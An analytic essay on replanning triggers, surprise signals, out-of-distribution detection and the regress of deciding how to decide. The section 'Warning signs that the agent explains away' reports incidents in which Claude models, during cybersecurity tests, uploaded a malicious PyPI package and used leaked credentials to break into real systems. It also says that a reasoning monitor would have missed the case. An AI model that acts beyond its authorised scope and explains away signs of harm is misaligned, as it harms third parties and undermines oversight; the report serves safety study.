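When an experimenter spoils an overtrained rat's food, the lever is as familiar as before, so its novelty is low. The cached value of pressing it and the variance of that value have not changed since training.

Pressing produces prediction errors during the test because no pellets arrive. But in the experiments that Daw and colleagues describe, a comparison group whose food is still good gets no pellets either. Suppose pressing has a cached value of 0.9 in both groups, and each unrewarded press lowers it by 10%. The first three presses then produce errors of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 in both groups. A trigger set at 0.5 would fire in both, and one set at 0.95 would fire in neither. If only one press in ten brought a pellet during training, the cached value would be about 0.1, so an unrewarded press would produce an error of only about 0.1.

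Outside the laboratory, pressing the lever would deliver the spoiled pellet, but the error would reflect the pellet's new value only after the rat had eaten it.

The rat's one very surprising experience was falling ill after eating the pellets. This happened away from the lever, so a trigger that considers only the current choice cannot use it, but a planning method called prioritized sweeping can. When an experience changes the value of a situation by more than a threshold, the agent uses its model to find the actions that lead there, revises their cached values, and works backwards to earlier actions. Suppose the pellet's value falls from 1 to 0, each step back discounts the change by 5%, and the threshold is 0.1. The value of visiting the tray falls by 0.95 and the value of pressing the lever by 0.90, so the agent corrects both before it next sees the lever. This works only if its model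 connects the pellets that made it ill with the pellets that the lever delivers. Since overtrained rats keep pressing, any such process in their brains evidently does not correct the value of pressing the lever.

### The old plan still works

In Sutton and Barto's shortcut maze, a textbook example from reinforcement learning, a barrier stands between the start and the goal, and at first the only way around it is on the left. After 3,000 steps, a shorter path opens on the right, while the longer one stays open. The agent, Dyna-Q, learns cached values from its real steps and records where each action led. After each real step, it also updates some of its values by replaying recorded steps. It usually takes the action with the highest cached value and occasionally takes a random one. Dyna-Q was still taking the longer path when the simulation ended at 6,000 steps.

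Each step along the long path led where the model predicted, so a surprise trigger had nothing to detect. In a companion example, the short path closed and a longer one opened. The agent ran into the barrier, wandered behind it for a while without reward, and eventually found the new path. Unlike a change for the worse, which makes the old plan fail, a change for the better may not affect that plan at all.

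More planning would not have helped Dyna-Q. Its model contained no opening on the right, so every replay confirmed that stepping right wasted time. Random actions are also unlikely to reveal the opening, because the agent would need several in a row. If it acts randomly on one step in ten and chooses among four actions, it takes a particular unfavoured action with probability 0.025, and five such actions in a row with a probability of about one in a hundred million.

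A modified agent, Dyna-Q+, did find the shortcut. It keeps a clock for every action in every situation and adds a bonus to the reward in its simulated steps:

simulated reward = r + κ√τ,

where r is the reward that the model predicts, τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action, and κ is a small constant. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the agent discounts by 5% per step, and the long path takes 16 steps. Following the path is worth 0.463. Stepping right and coming back would add two steps and reduce this to 0.418, a loss of 0.045. With κ = 0.001, the bonus for stepping right exceeds that loss once the agent has not tried it for about 2,000 steps. Because the agent plans with these bonuses, it can also find long sequences of untried actions and carry them out.

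The bonus grows with time alone, so the agent keeps testing actions even when nothing has changed. Dyna-Q+ led Dyna-Q before the shortcut opened, but its lead narrowed slightly during that period, probably because of this testing.

The bonus makes an agent explore, which Dyna-Q needed to do because its model was wrong. A similar rule based on elapsed time could also trigger planning. Suppose the driver has read about a new bridge but still takes the old route, where every journey goes as expected. If only errors trigger planning, the driver will never work out that the bridge is quicker. A rule to replan once a month would trigger planning even when nothing has gone wrong.

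### The agent's representation omits what changed

A visible change can leave the signal unaffected. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested triggers in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but not afterwards.

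When the trigger fired, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins chose the next action, so the slow mode was advice rather than planning. Trinh and colleagues tried seven triggers on 1,000 levels. Five used the first agent's action probabilities, or the raw scores behind them, and fired when no action stood out clearly. The other two used Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map familiar observations close to a central point and then measures how far a new one falls from it. One version received the game's image, and the other received the first agent's internal representation of it.

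Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from the training levels. For the five triggers based on action scores, a threshold at the 20th percentile led to requests for help on close to 20% of steps, about what one would expect if moving the coin had not changed the scores on average.

All seven triggers helped the agent collect the coin more often than it did alone. But the five based on action scores fired mostly at the far wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's uncertainty rose at the wall because the level no longer ended there, as it had in training. Asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than these five triggers and about as well as the two Deep SVDD ones. Random requests probably did well because many came early in the level, when the helper could still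 guide the agent to the coin. As in Zhang and colleagues' pushing experiment, a trigger can improve results without identifying the right moments.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much better a trigger could be by training two gates directly on the test levels, which a designer could not normally do. Both gates far outperformed the seven triggers and random requests. The gate that took the game's image as input triggered help requests on 11.4% of steps with the coin visible and on none without it. The gate that took only the agent's internal representation as input triggered them on 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. Its requests tended to come near ledges, where the coin was often located in the test levels.

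Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin. This would explain the late requests, because the coin was always at the end of the level and the agent never needed to recognise it. But the evidence is indirect. The second gate may have come to rely on ledges because that worked well enough, even if the representation contained some information about the coin. Training a network to locate the coin from the representation would be a more direct test.

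*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which supplied the levels with moved coins, also reports evidence that the coin had at least some influence on its agent. The agent missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, which it could only run into by chance. The influence may be small. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the right collected moved coins on 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent did so on 55.50%.

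*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested whether the problem is peculiar to CoinRun. It compared 23 ways of deciding when to hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. Each request for the expert reduced the agent's reward, and the study varied the size of that reduction. No method came first in more than three environments, and handing over at random beat more sophisticated methods in several.

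Better thresholds would have helped little. When Danesh and colleagues chose each threshold using the test tasks, results barely improved in most environments, although CoinRun was one of the exceptions. Gates trained on the test tasks did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, trained gates did better when they also received the raw observation than when they saw only the agent's internal state. An agent trained only to act on its own apparently does not learn to record, in an easily readable form, when it needs help.

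The remedy is to change what the agent or the gate can represent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents ignored the coin less often when more of their training levels placed it randomly. But to add such levels, the designer has to know in advance that the coin might move.

### The detector measures something else

A detector can also receive all the relevant information and still give an unfamiliar situation a low score. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that a model trained to estimate how probable an image is can give a higher probability to images unlike its training data than to familiar ones, contrary to an early hope for such models. They trained a model on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new photographs of the same kinds and on pictures of house numbers.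 Surprise, measured in bits for each of the 3,072 values that make up an image, averaged 3.464 for the photographs of familiar kinds and 2.389 for the house numbers. The house numbers were therefore less surprising by about 3,300 bits per image, and a trigger set to fire on improbable images would have fired on the familiar kinds first.

Two other types of model behaved the same way, as did models trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how much the pixels in each collection vary. To see how this can happen in a simpler case, suppose an agent describes each situation with 100 independent features, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a familiar situation is then about 100, and almost always between 60 and 150. A situation in which all 100 features are exactly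 average has a distance of 0 and the highest possible probability density. The agent has never met anything like it, but a gate that fires only on large distances, such as Goh and colleagues', would not fire. Making the gate also fire on unusually small distances would fix this case.

Many detectors instead use a classifier, a network trained to sort inputs into known categories. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this training doesn't require the network to learn what distinguishes its training data from everything else. A network that sorts cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the plane shares the features that separate dogs from cats. The network's uncertainty measures how unclear the choice of label is, and the distance between its internal features measures similarity on the features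 it needed for sorting, so neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data.

Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured how unusual each image was by the Mahalanobis distance of its features. A dog scored as more unusual than a familiar image with probability 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. The training task had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat. Larger networks trained on many categories do better, but even the largest one tested had an error of more than 5% on a difficult collection of unfamiliar images. This error remained when they trained a simple classifier on labelled features from both familiar and unfamiliar images.

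Detectors based on uncertainty missed more unfamiliar inputs. For 14 image classifiers, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed as familiar. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too. When a language classifier received sentence pairs from two other datasets, over 90% passed as familiar.

Mathematical results suggest that no single detector will work everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a 2022 paper on when a program can learn to detect unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if one method gets as close as desired to the best available detector as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. They prove that detection is not learnable if the combinations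 are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, and that it can be unlearnable even without overlap.

Familiar examples can be pictured, roughly, as points on a map. A detector that accepts only the exact points it has seen will reject new examples of familiar kinds. If it also accepts the gaps between those points, it may accept unfamiliar examples that lie there. If the number of possible inputs is finite, enough examples will eventually fill the gaps. This fits one of the theorems of Fang and colleagues, which covers a common type of neural network and assumes that familiar and unfamiliar data do not overlap. Under those conditions, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

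These are worst-case results. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable in some practical settings, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that different situations need different detectors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative results to a weaker definition of learnability and gives a learning method for each case where detection is learnable.

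Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar data would sometimes trigger planning at the wrong time. Li and colleagues point out that designers often want a system to handle a mild change, such as images from a different hospital, without flagging it. If the fast mode can handle the change, planning is unnecessary. The detector would also fail to trigger planning after devaluation, because the lever is completely familiar.

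### Warning signs that the agent explains away

An agent may also notice evidence of a new situation but interpret it as harmless. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

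There were plenty of signs that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each result that the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% as real. In its written reasoning during the incident, the model clearly identified only about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. When it encountered protection against automated registration on PyPI's sign-up page, the model first wrote that this looked like the real internet, then one step later that it was probably simulated.

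Part of the gap between 79% and 1% may come from the method, because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original could ignore. Anthropic therefore also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the 250th action, the share had fallen to about 15%, even though more evidence had accumulated.

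An agent's interpretation of what it sees can suppress the signal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.01 that its surroundings are real, then sees three signs, each five times as likely in a real system as in a simulation. The probability rises to 0.05, then 0.20, then 0.56. But if the agent decides each time that an elaborate simulation would be just as likely to produce the sign, the probability stays at 0.01 and the Bayesian surprise is zero, however many signs it sees.

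Belief was only part of the difficulty. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to the upload, after editing the record to make the internet look more obviously real. The share of runs in which the model said in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the edits. Adding one explicit statement that the target was a live host on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route. A trigger that fires on a stated doubt would therefore have to interrupt the action as well as record the doubt.

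Anthropic also varied when it reminded the model which systems the task covered. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came immediately before the next action, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" also contributed to the biased reading of evidence.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it later recognised the mistake, though in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic used language models to classify much of this material, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage.

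### The trade between misses and false alarms

The signal can also be high in a familiar situation, when the uncertainty comes from noise that learning cannot remove. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, show several objects but carry only one label. A classifier is rightly unsure which label applies, even though it was trained on photographs from the same collection. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty was much higher for these images than for other familiar ones. Unfamiliar images had higher uncertainty than these images only about 60% of the time. A gate based on this uncertainty would often start the slow mode for a familiar image, such as a picture of a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse.

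Researchers plot a curve that shows, for every threshold, the share of unfamiliar cases a detector catches and the share of familiar ones it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar cases but also flags more familiar ones. Suppose the driver's signal averages 0 on mornings when the road is open and 1 when it is blocked, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The road is blocked on 100 of 10,000 mornings.

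| Threshold | Blockages caught | Blockages missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra blockage caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 84 | 225 | 14 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1,571 | 39 |
| 0 | 84 | 16 | 4,950 | 99 |

With the earlier stakes, the driver can accept up to 29 false alarms for each blockage caught. The best of these three thresholds is therefore 2, although it misses 84% of blockages. A threshold of 1 causes about 31 false alarms for each blockage caught, which is slightly worse than never checking.

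More noise worsens the trade-off between catching blockages and avoiding false alarms. If the standard deviation doubles and the threshold stays at 2, false alarms rise from 225 to 1,571, while the number of blockages caught rises only from 16 to 31.

Measuring disagreement between several networks, or between several runs of one network as PACT does, should avoid most false alarms from ambiguous photographs, but it can miss more unfamiliar inputs. As training data accumulate, the networks' predictions become more certain and may agree even on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues showed this with a classifier that estimated its uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. As the amount of familiar training data grew, that estimate became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it was little better than an ordinary network's uncertainty.

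### Combining different signals

If signals miss different cases, an agent could use several and plan when any of them fires. Suppose two signals each miss half of the situations that require planning and raise false alarms in 5% of the others. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 25% and raise false alarms in just under 10%. If both miss the same situations, the second signal catches nothing new and can only add false alarms.

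Combining distance and uncertainty scores has had mixed results in image classifiers. Li and colleagues put one score of each kind on the same scale and added them. For some networks, the sum detected unfamiliar textures better than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on two other image collections. A more elaborate combination called ViM did not consistently beat the single scores. Both scores come from the same network, so both can miss an unfamiliar image whose features look familiar.

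Signals that use different inputs are more likely to catch what the others miss. For instance, tracking how long each action had gone untried revealed the shortcut, which visit counts would not have done. The gates trained by Danesh and colleagues also usually did better when given the raw observation as well as the agent's internal state, although they had the advantage of training on the test tasks.

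Anthropic's tests of its monitoring systems are another example. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have caught the other incidents but missed the Mythos 5 one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. Classifiers that detect cyberattacks would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. However, these systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than unfamiliar situations, and Anthropic ran the tests after it knew what had happened.

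## Whether a trigger ends the regress or moves it

A trigger that misses some situations can still be worth having if it takes little effort and catches enough of the others. But someone has to weigh the misses against the effort saved, which is itself thinking about when to think. Whether this restarts the regress depends on what the steps of the regress are.

The regress may be an endless series of computations that the agent has to finish before it can act, or it may be a series of reasons. The driver checks for closures after a slow journey because slow journeys often mean roadworks. Someone can then ask why ten minutes is the right delay to act on, and the answer will rest on a further reason that can be questioned in the same way. The driver can set off without answering, but it remains unclear whether the method is good. The philosopher Lin is asking about the series of reasons when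 he asks what makes it rational to stop at some finite point.

### How a fixed trigger stops the computations

The regress of computations arises only if an agent chooses whether to carry out each computation, and every such choice takes a computation of its own. The driver's rule involves no such choices. After every journey, the driver compares the delay with ten minutes, without first deciding whether to do so. The result determines whether the driver checks for closures the next morning, so the driver doesn't decide that either.

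A trigger ends the regress only if the planning it starts also stops by a fixed rule, such as a time limit. Otherwise the agent has to decide when to stop planning. The agent must also follow the trigger without reflection. A driver who wonders whether a journey was slow enough to matter is again deciding whether to replan.

Some designers describe their triggers as reasoning about reasoning, which would suggest that another level could follow. Cariani disagrees about a rule that Schut and colleagues tested in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes. The rule divides the agent's average distance from all locations on the grid by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. If the result is greater than the distance to the hole it is heading for, the agent carries on. Otherwise it deliberates again. For example, if the average distance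 is 8 and the target is 6 steps away, the agent carries on after one new hole, because 8 is greater than 6, but deliberates after two, because the result drops to 4. Schut and colleagues interpret the two numbers being compared as estimates of the value of deliberating and of carrying on. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani argues that the agent is only running a basic test on its surroundings. If so, the rule involves no reasoning about reasoning for a higher level to regulate.

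Cariani also points out that the test used to stop the computations can predict only imperfectly what deliberation would conclude, because it has to take less computation than deliberation. If it could predict this perfectly, the agent would not need to deliberate.

### What a threshold takes for granted

Suppose the driver can read the probability of a blockage, p, directly and sets the threshold at the break-even value of 0.3/9, or about 0.033. Then the payoffs rise tenfold, perhaps because the driver has a week of job interviews, while checking takes the same effort. The improvement from checking rises from 9p to 90p, and the break-even probability falls to 0.0033. When p is 0.02, skipping the check used to save 0.12 but now forgoes 1.5. A driver who keeps the old threshold still skips the check, and nothing in the signal shows that the threshold is out of date, because p hasn't changed.

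Doubling the effort of checking also doubles the break-even probability. Checking stops being worthwhile when a blockage is very likely. Once p is above 0.1, the driver would take route B without checking, so a check can help only by revealing that A is open. The average improvement is then 1 − p, which is less than the 0.3 effort of checking when p is above 0.7. A trigger that fires at every probability above 0.033 would therefore prompt checks that aren't worth the effort on mornings when p is above 0.7.

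With a noisy signal, the best threshold also depends on how the signal relates to blockages. For the noisy signal described earlier, which averages 0 when the road is open and 1 when it is blocked, the best threshold is about 1.7 with the original payoffs and about −0.6 with the larger ones. At the lower threshold, the driver catches 95% of blockages instead of 23%, but checks on 73% of the mornings when the road is open instead of 4%. With the larger payoffs, the driver would gain 0.20 a morning over never checking by keeping the old threshold, 0.63 by using the new one, and 0.60 by checking every morning without any signal.

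A fixed threshold is therefore a cached estimate of the value of computation, and it goes out of date as other cached values do. The driver's threshold stays the same when the stakes rise, just as an overtrained rat's cached value for the lever does when the food is spoiled.

An agent can store fewer assumptions if it calculates more. The driver could multiply the probability of a blockage by B's current value, and check when the product exceeds 0.3. This takes one extra multiplication and adapts immediately to larger payoffs, but it still assumes that checking takes effort worth 0.3.

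Cariani traces a similar series of improvements in Tileworld. In an early experiment by Pollack and Ringuette, the agent reconsidered its target when another hole was worth more points by at least a set margin. This rule suits an agent that is trying to score as many points as possible, but an agent trying to reach a certain total as early as possible may do better with a smaller hole nearby. Comparing the overall desirability of the two targets would cover both cases, but that comparison is most of what deliberation does, so the agent would save little computation. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider whenever an alternative is sufficiently valuable in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation, though someone still has to decide how much value is sufficient.

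### Learning the threshold

If a threshold is a cached value, an agent might learn it from experience, like other cached values. *Learning to select computations* tests a method of this kind. The method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted sum of quantities that are fairly easy to calculate, including the improvement expected from one more computation, the improvement expected from perfect information, and the penalty for computing. During training, the program tries different weights and keeps those that give the highest average reward after subtracting the penalty. The method came close to the best possible performance on three kinds of problem.

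In one problem, an agent had to predict which of two outcomes would occur, earning 1 if correct and losing 1 if wrong. It could first carry out up to 29 computations, each providing a little noisy evidence. This problem is small enough to calculate the true value of each computation. When each computation reduced the reward by 0.001, the formula best matched these values with weights of 0.76 for perfect information, 0.46 for one more computation and 4.5 for the deduction. When the deduction was 0.1, the best weights were 0, 1 and 1. The best weights changed with the deduction even though the formula already included it. Weights learned with one deduction may be wrong with another, just as a threshold learned at low stakes is wrong at high ones.

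If the agent learns the number, nobody has to choose it by hand, and an agent that keeps learning can follow gradual changes. But the designer still chooses the training problems, the reward and the speed of learning, and the agent has to meet enough relevant cases. With the larger payoffs, the driver must recognise blockage probabilities as low as 0.0033, or one blockage in 300 mornings. A driver who commutes 250 days a year would wait more than a year, on average, to see one.

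A built-in stopping rule can also contain an assumption. Lin and colleagues used an approximation that includes the benefit of only one more step of thought. *Learning to select computations* notes that such a rule is optimal when each computation helps less than the one before, but makes the agent stop too early otherwise. Its example is an emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a city before a tornado. One simulation of the storm may not give enough confidence to call off the evacuation, although two might. A manager who considers only the benefit of the next simulation would therefore not run any.

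### Judging habits instead of single decisions

Michael Bratman's 1987 theory of intention offers a reason to accept a threshold without defending each decision it produces. Bratman recognised that people usually keep or reopen settled plans without reflecting. In such cases, as Cariani explains, he judges the person's general habits of reconsideration. Keeping a plan is rational if it results from habits that are reasonable to have, and whether they are reasonable depends broadly on their consequences.

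This suits agents that cannot weigh every case. If the driver's rule does better over the years than any other the driver could follow, one morning in a traffic jam is not a reason to reject it. The driver can act reasonably without calculating anything at the time.

But we then have to ask what makes the habit reasonable, rather than the decision, and the answer depends on which mornings we count. A threshold of 0.033 may be excellent over a working life but poor during the week of interviews. Judging the habit by its consequences does not settle which period to use.

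Thorstad raises a different objection to views on which an action is rational because a rational procedure produced it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Thorstad argues that they may be controlling their thinking sensibly, since anyone who doesn't check every shortcut will sometimes rely on a bad one. But their answer and the reasoning behind it are poor. Thorstad therefore proposes judging actions, ways of deliberating and ways of controlling deliberation separately, each by whether it is the best available. The driver could then have the best possible trigger and still make a mistake by not checking on a morning when it doesn't fire.

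### Optimising the program in advance

Engineers can ask which program an agent should have before it faces any decisions. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, published in 1995, object to the goal of choosing the best computations for every decision, because that choice can be harder than the original problem. Instead, they define the best program for a given machine M as

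l* = argmax Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E),

where the maximum is over all programs l that the machine can run. V is the value of what happens when it runs program l in environment E, and p(E) is the probability that the designer gives to that environment. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory could hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them would have the best expected results at tournament chess, even if no one knows which. Because the machine can run that program, the standard never demands the impossible.

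A program with an imperfect trigger can be optimal in this sense. In the earlier example, half of all mornings are quiet and half are digging mornings. The table shows the average gain per morning compared with never checking, assuming the driver can hear the drills from home and so can tell without effort which kind of morning it is.

| Program | Original payoffs | Payoffs ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
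| Check on digging mornings only | 0.21 | 3.45 |
| Check every morning | 0.15 | 4.20 |

With the original payoffs, the trigger is the best program, although it misses every blockage that occurs on a quiet morning. A designer could justify putting a lot of thought into finding it once, because it gains 0.06 more per morning than constant checking, which adds up to 60 over 1,000 mornings. Thinking it through afresh every morning would be worthwhile only if doing so reduced that morning's payoff by less than 0.06.

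With the larger payoffs, checking every morning is better, so the program is optimal only if the designer assumed the right payoffs. The designer also has to supply p(E) and decide how long to search for a good program. Russell and Subramanian show how to construct optimal programs for a simple class of machines, using the example of a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. The designer of the sorter knows the probability distribution of arrival times, how long each reading method takes, and how well it works. Russell and Subramanian also construct programs that meet a weaker standard of optimality under any time pressure. For these, the designer doesn't need to know the distribution of arrival times, but still needs to know how long each method takes and how well it works.

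Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, argues that rationality is best seen as a property of the relationship between an agent and its designer. This view fits replanning triggers well. The agent runs its program without asking whether the program is good, and the designer takes over the regress of reasons. A human designer has limited time and must also stop somewhere.

### Modelling the whole hierarchy

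Lipman tried to describe every level of the regress at once. Each way of resolving an uncertainty becomes an option with its own uncertainty, and the description is complete if repeating this step adds nothing new. Lipman therefore looked for a set of options O such that O = F(O), where F(O) is the set of options for dealing with the uncertainty about O.

A description that includes every finite level is generally still incomplete. The driver could follow a procedure that investigates a question from level one, then one from level two, and so on without end. This procedure belongs to no finite level, so it is a new option that the driver may also be uncertain about. Lipman therefore extended the series beyond the finite levels, using the numbers mathematicians use to count past infinity, and proved that a long enough series reaches a complete description. The finite levels are enough in simpler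 cases, such as when every computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many sources of uncertainty, and no procedure exceeds a set number of steps.

An economist constructs this series to describe the agent, but the agent does not work through it. Lipman argues that once the description includes every way of improving a decision, the agent can only take the option that looks best to it. Economists can then say without contradiction that people with limited rationality choose what they see as the best way of deciding.

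The model takes the agent's perceptions of the options as given, and Lipman accepts that they may be totally inaccurate. A driver who badly underestimates the stakes and never checks still fits the model. Perceptions may even depend on the order in which the options are listed. Given 45,000 strategies, a person will probably notice that the second is always better than the first, but might not if the better one were in row 20,000. Lipman calls the formation of such beliefs an important and difficult problem.

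The proof shows that a complete description exists but not how to construct one. Lipman also notes that, in the complete description, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. The driver would need another procedure to learn how well the checking rule works, and could be uncertain about that one too. Lipman shows that the regress does not make the theory inconsistent, but gives no reason to trust any particular threshold.

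Thorstad objects that the higher levels have little to do with the problems that limited agents face. This objection is weaker against Lipman, who treats the levels as part of the economist's description, than it would be against a theory of how people should think.

Trammell (2021) applies the idea of convergence to reasons. Someone may be unsure which principle to follow, unsure how to choose under that uncertainty, and so on. Trammell proves that, under certain conditions, the series converges on a definite value for each of a finite set of actions. One condition is that numbers can represent how much better one action is than another.

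Endless doubts can have a limited effect. Suppose the driver's first doubt moves the threshold by 0.008, and each later doubt moves it at most half as far as the one before. All the doubts together move it by at most 0.016. But doubts about a trigger need not shrink like this. The driver might consider several small corrections to the signal before noticing that the payoffs have risen tenfold.

### Whether an endless series of reasons is a problem

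Holly Smith raised the possibility that the regress is harmless in the title of a 1991 chapter, *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* Some endless series are harmless. Every whole number has a successor, but people can still count to ten. Philosophers call a regress vicious if each step depends on completing the next. The regress of computations is vicious because an agent that must finish every computation before acting will never act, and a trigger prevents this by firing without a prior decision. The regress of reasons is vicious only if a method is unreasonable to use until its user has justified it completely, a standard that would also rule out relying on a watch or a map.

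A weaker standard still requires some reason for stopping. Thorstad discusses the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal to stop at some level and settle for a satisfactory result, but objects that acting without further thought doesn't guarantee such a result and that people often deliberate about what to count as satisfactory. Setting a threshold can require deliberation too. Thorstad instead treats each level as a separate decision problem and argues that the best response to a high-level one may be to do nothing, because thinking at that level would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

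Arithmetic supports this in the driver's case. Knowing for certain whether route A is open improves the choice by 9p if p, the probability of a blockage, is at most 0.1, and by 1 − p if it is higher. The improvement is greatest at p = 0.1, where it is 0.9. Thinking about this morning's route is therefore worth at most 0.9, however many levels it covers. The driver can use this limit without estimating p or moving up a level, but does need to know the payoffs, since the limit rises to 9 if they are ten times larger. Thinking that also improves later journeys can be worth more.

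An unexamined assumption does the most harm when the stakes are high, nothing prompts the agent to revise it, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake.

### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must avoid irreversible mistakes. In each round, the agent either acts by itself or asks a mentor what to do. It tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks compound quickly. An agent with a 99.9% chance in each round has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 rounds and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000.

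Plaut and colleagues prove that, even assuming the agent can apply what it learns from one input to similar ones, in general any algorithm either asks for help at a linear rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. At a linear rate, the number of requests grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so an agent that asks in 1% of rounds makes 100 requests in 10,000 rounds and 10,000 in a million. Asking that often does not guarantee safety, because the agent may ask in the wrong rounds.

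The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are not catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues provide an algorithm for this case. As the number of rounds grows, its regret (the amount by which it does worse than the mentor) and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero. The number of requests can still increase. If it equaled the square root of the number of rounds, for example, there would be 100 requests in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million.

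A trigger that rarely fires can therefore be safe, but only under assumptions about the world that the trigger cannot test. This result assumes that the mentor's behaviour is learnable and that similar inputs call for similar actions. The second assumption fails if a flooded street looks dry to the agent. The result also applies to getting help from a mentor who knows what to do, whereas an agent that plans with a mistaken model could plan in every round and still cause a catastrophe.

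### Scheduled and random checks

An agent can also plan at set intervals or at random moments. Keeping a count or drawing a random number takes almost no effort and involves no further decision, so these methods stop the regress of computations as well as a trigger does. They also need no signal, so the agent still plans when every signal is low.

Random checks are of little use against problems that last only a day. If the driver checks on a randomly chosen fraction f of mornings, the average gain is f × (9p − 0.3), so checking every morning is best when p is above 0.033 and never checking is best when p is below it. A driver who checks one morning in 25 will catch only 4% of one-day blockages.

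Occasional checks are more useful when a change lasts. Suppose a better route opens once every 500 mornings on average, and a driver could work out from the news whether one has opened. Each new route is worth an extra 0.5 a morning until the next one opens, and checking still takes effort worth 0.3. Checking every 25 mornings takes effort worth 0.012 a morning. The driver overlooks each new route for 12 mornings on average, which loses another 0.012 a morning, for a total of 0.024. The total would be 0.3 with a check every morning and 0.126 with a check every 250 mornings.

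The best interval is approximately

N = √(2c / hg),

where c is the effort of a check, h is the probability per morning that a better route opens, and g is what that route adds each morning. The interval is therefore another stored assumption about costs and stakes, but an error in it does less damage. If g rises tenfold, the best interval shrinks only by a factor of about three, from 25 mornings to 8. A driver who still checked every 25 mornings would lose 0.132 a morning, compared with about 0.07 at the better interval. By contrast, the break-even probability for checking route A fell by a factor of ten when the payoffs rose tenfold.

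Checks on a regular schedule can keep missing a regular event. For someone who commutes five days a week, every twenty-fifth morning falls on the same weekday. If that day is Friday, the driver will never learn from the checks that a market closes the road every Tuesday. Random checks would eventually fall on a Tuesday, but the gaps between them vary. With a 1 in 25 chance of checking each morning, the driver has about a 5% chance of going 75 mornings without a check, and overlooks a new route for 24 mornings on average instead of 12. In the example of better routes, this raises the total loss from 0.024 to 0.036 a morning.

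Cariani expects rules that respond to relevant changes to do strictly better than rules that follow a schedule. This is plausible if the agent can recognise which changes are relevant, but experiments show that this can be hard. Schedules borrowed from other tasks did as well as triggers in the experiments with pushed blocks, and random requests for help did as well as the best detectors in CoinRun.

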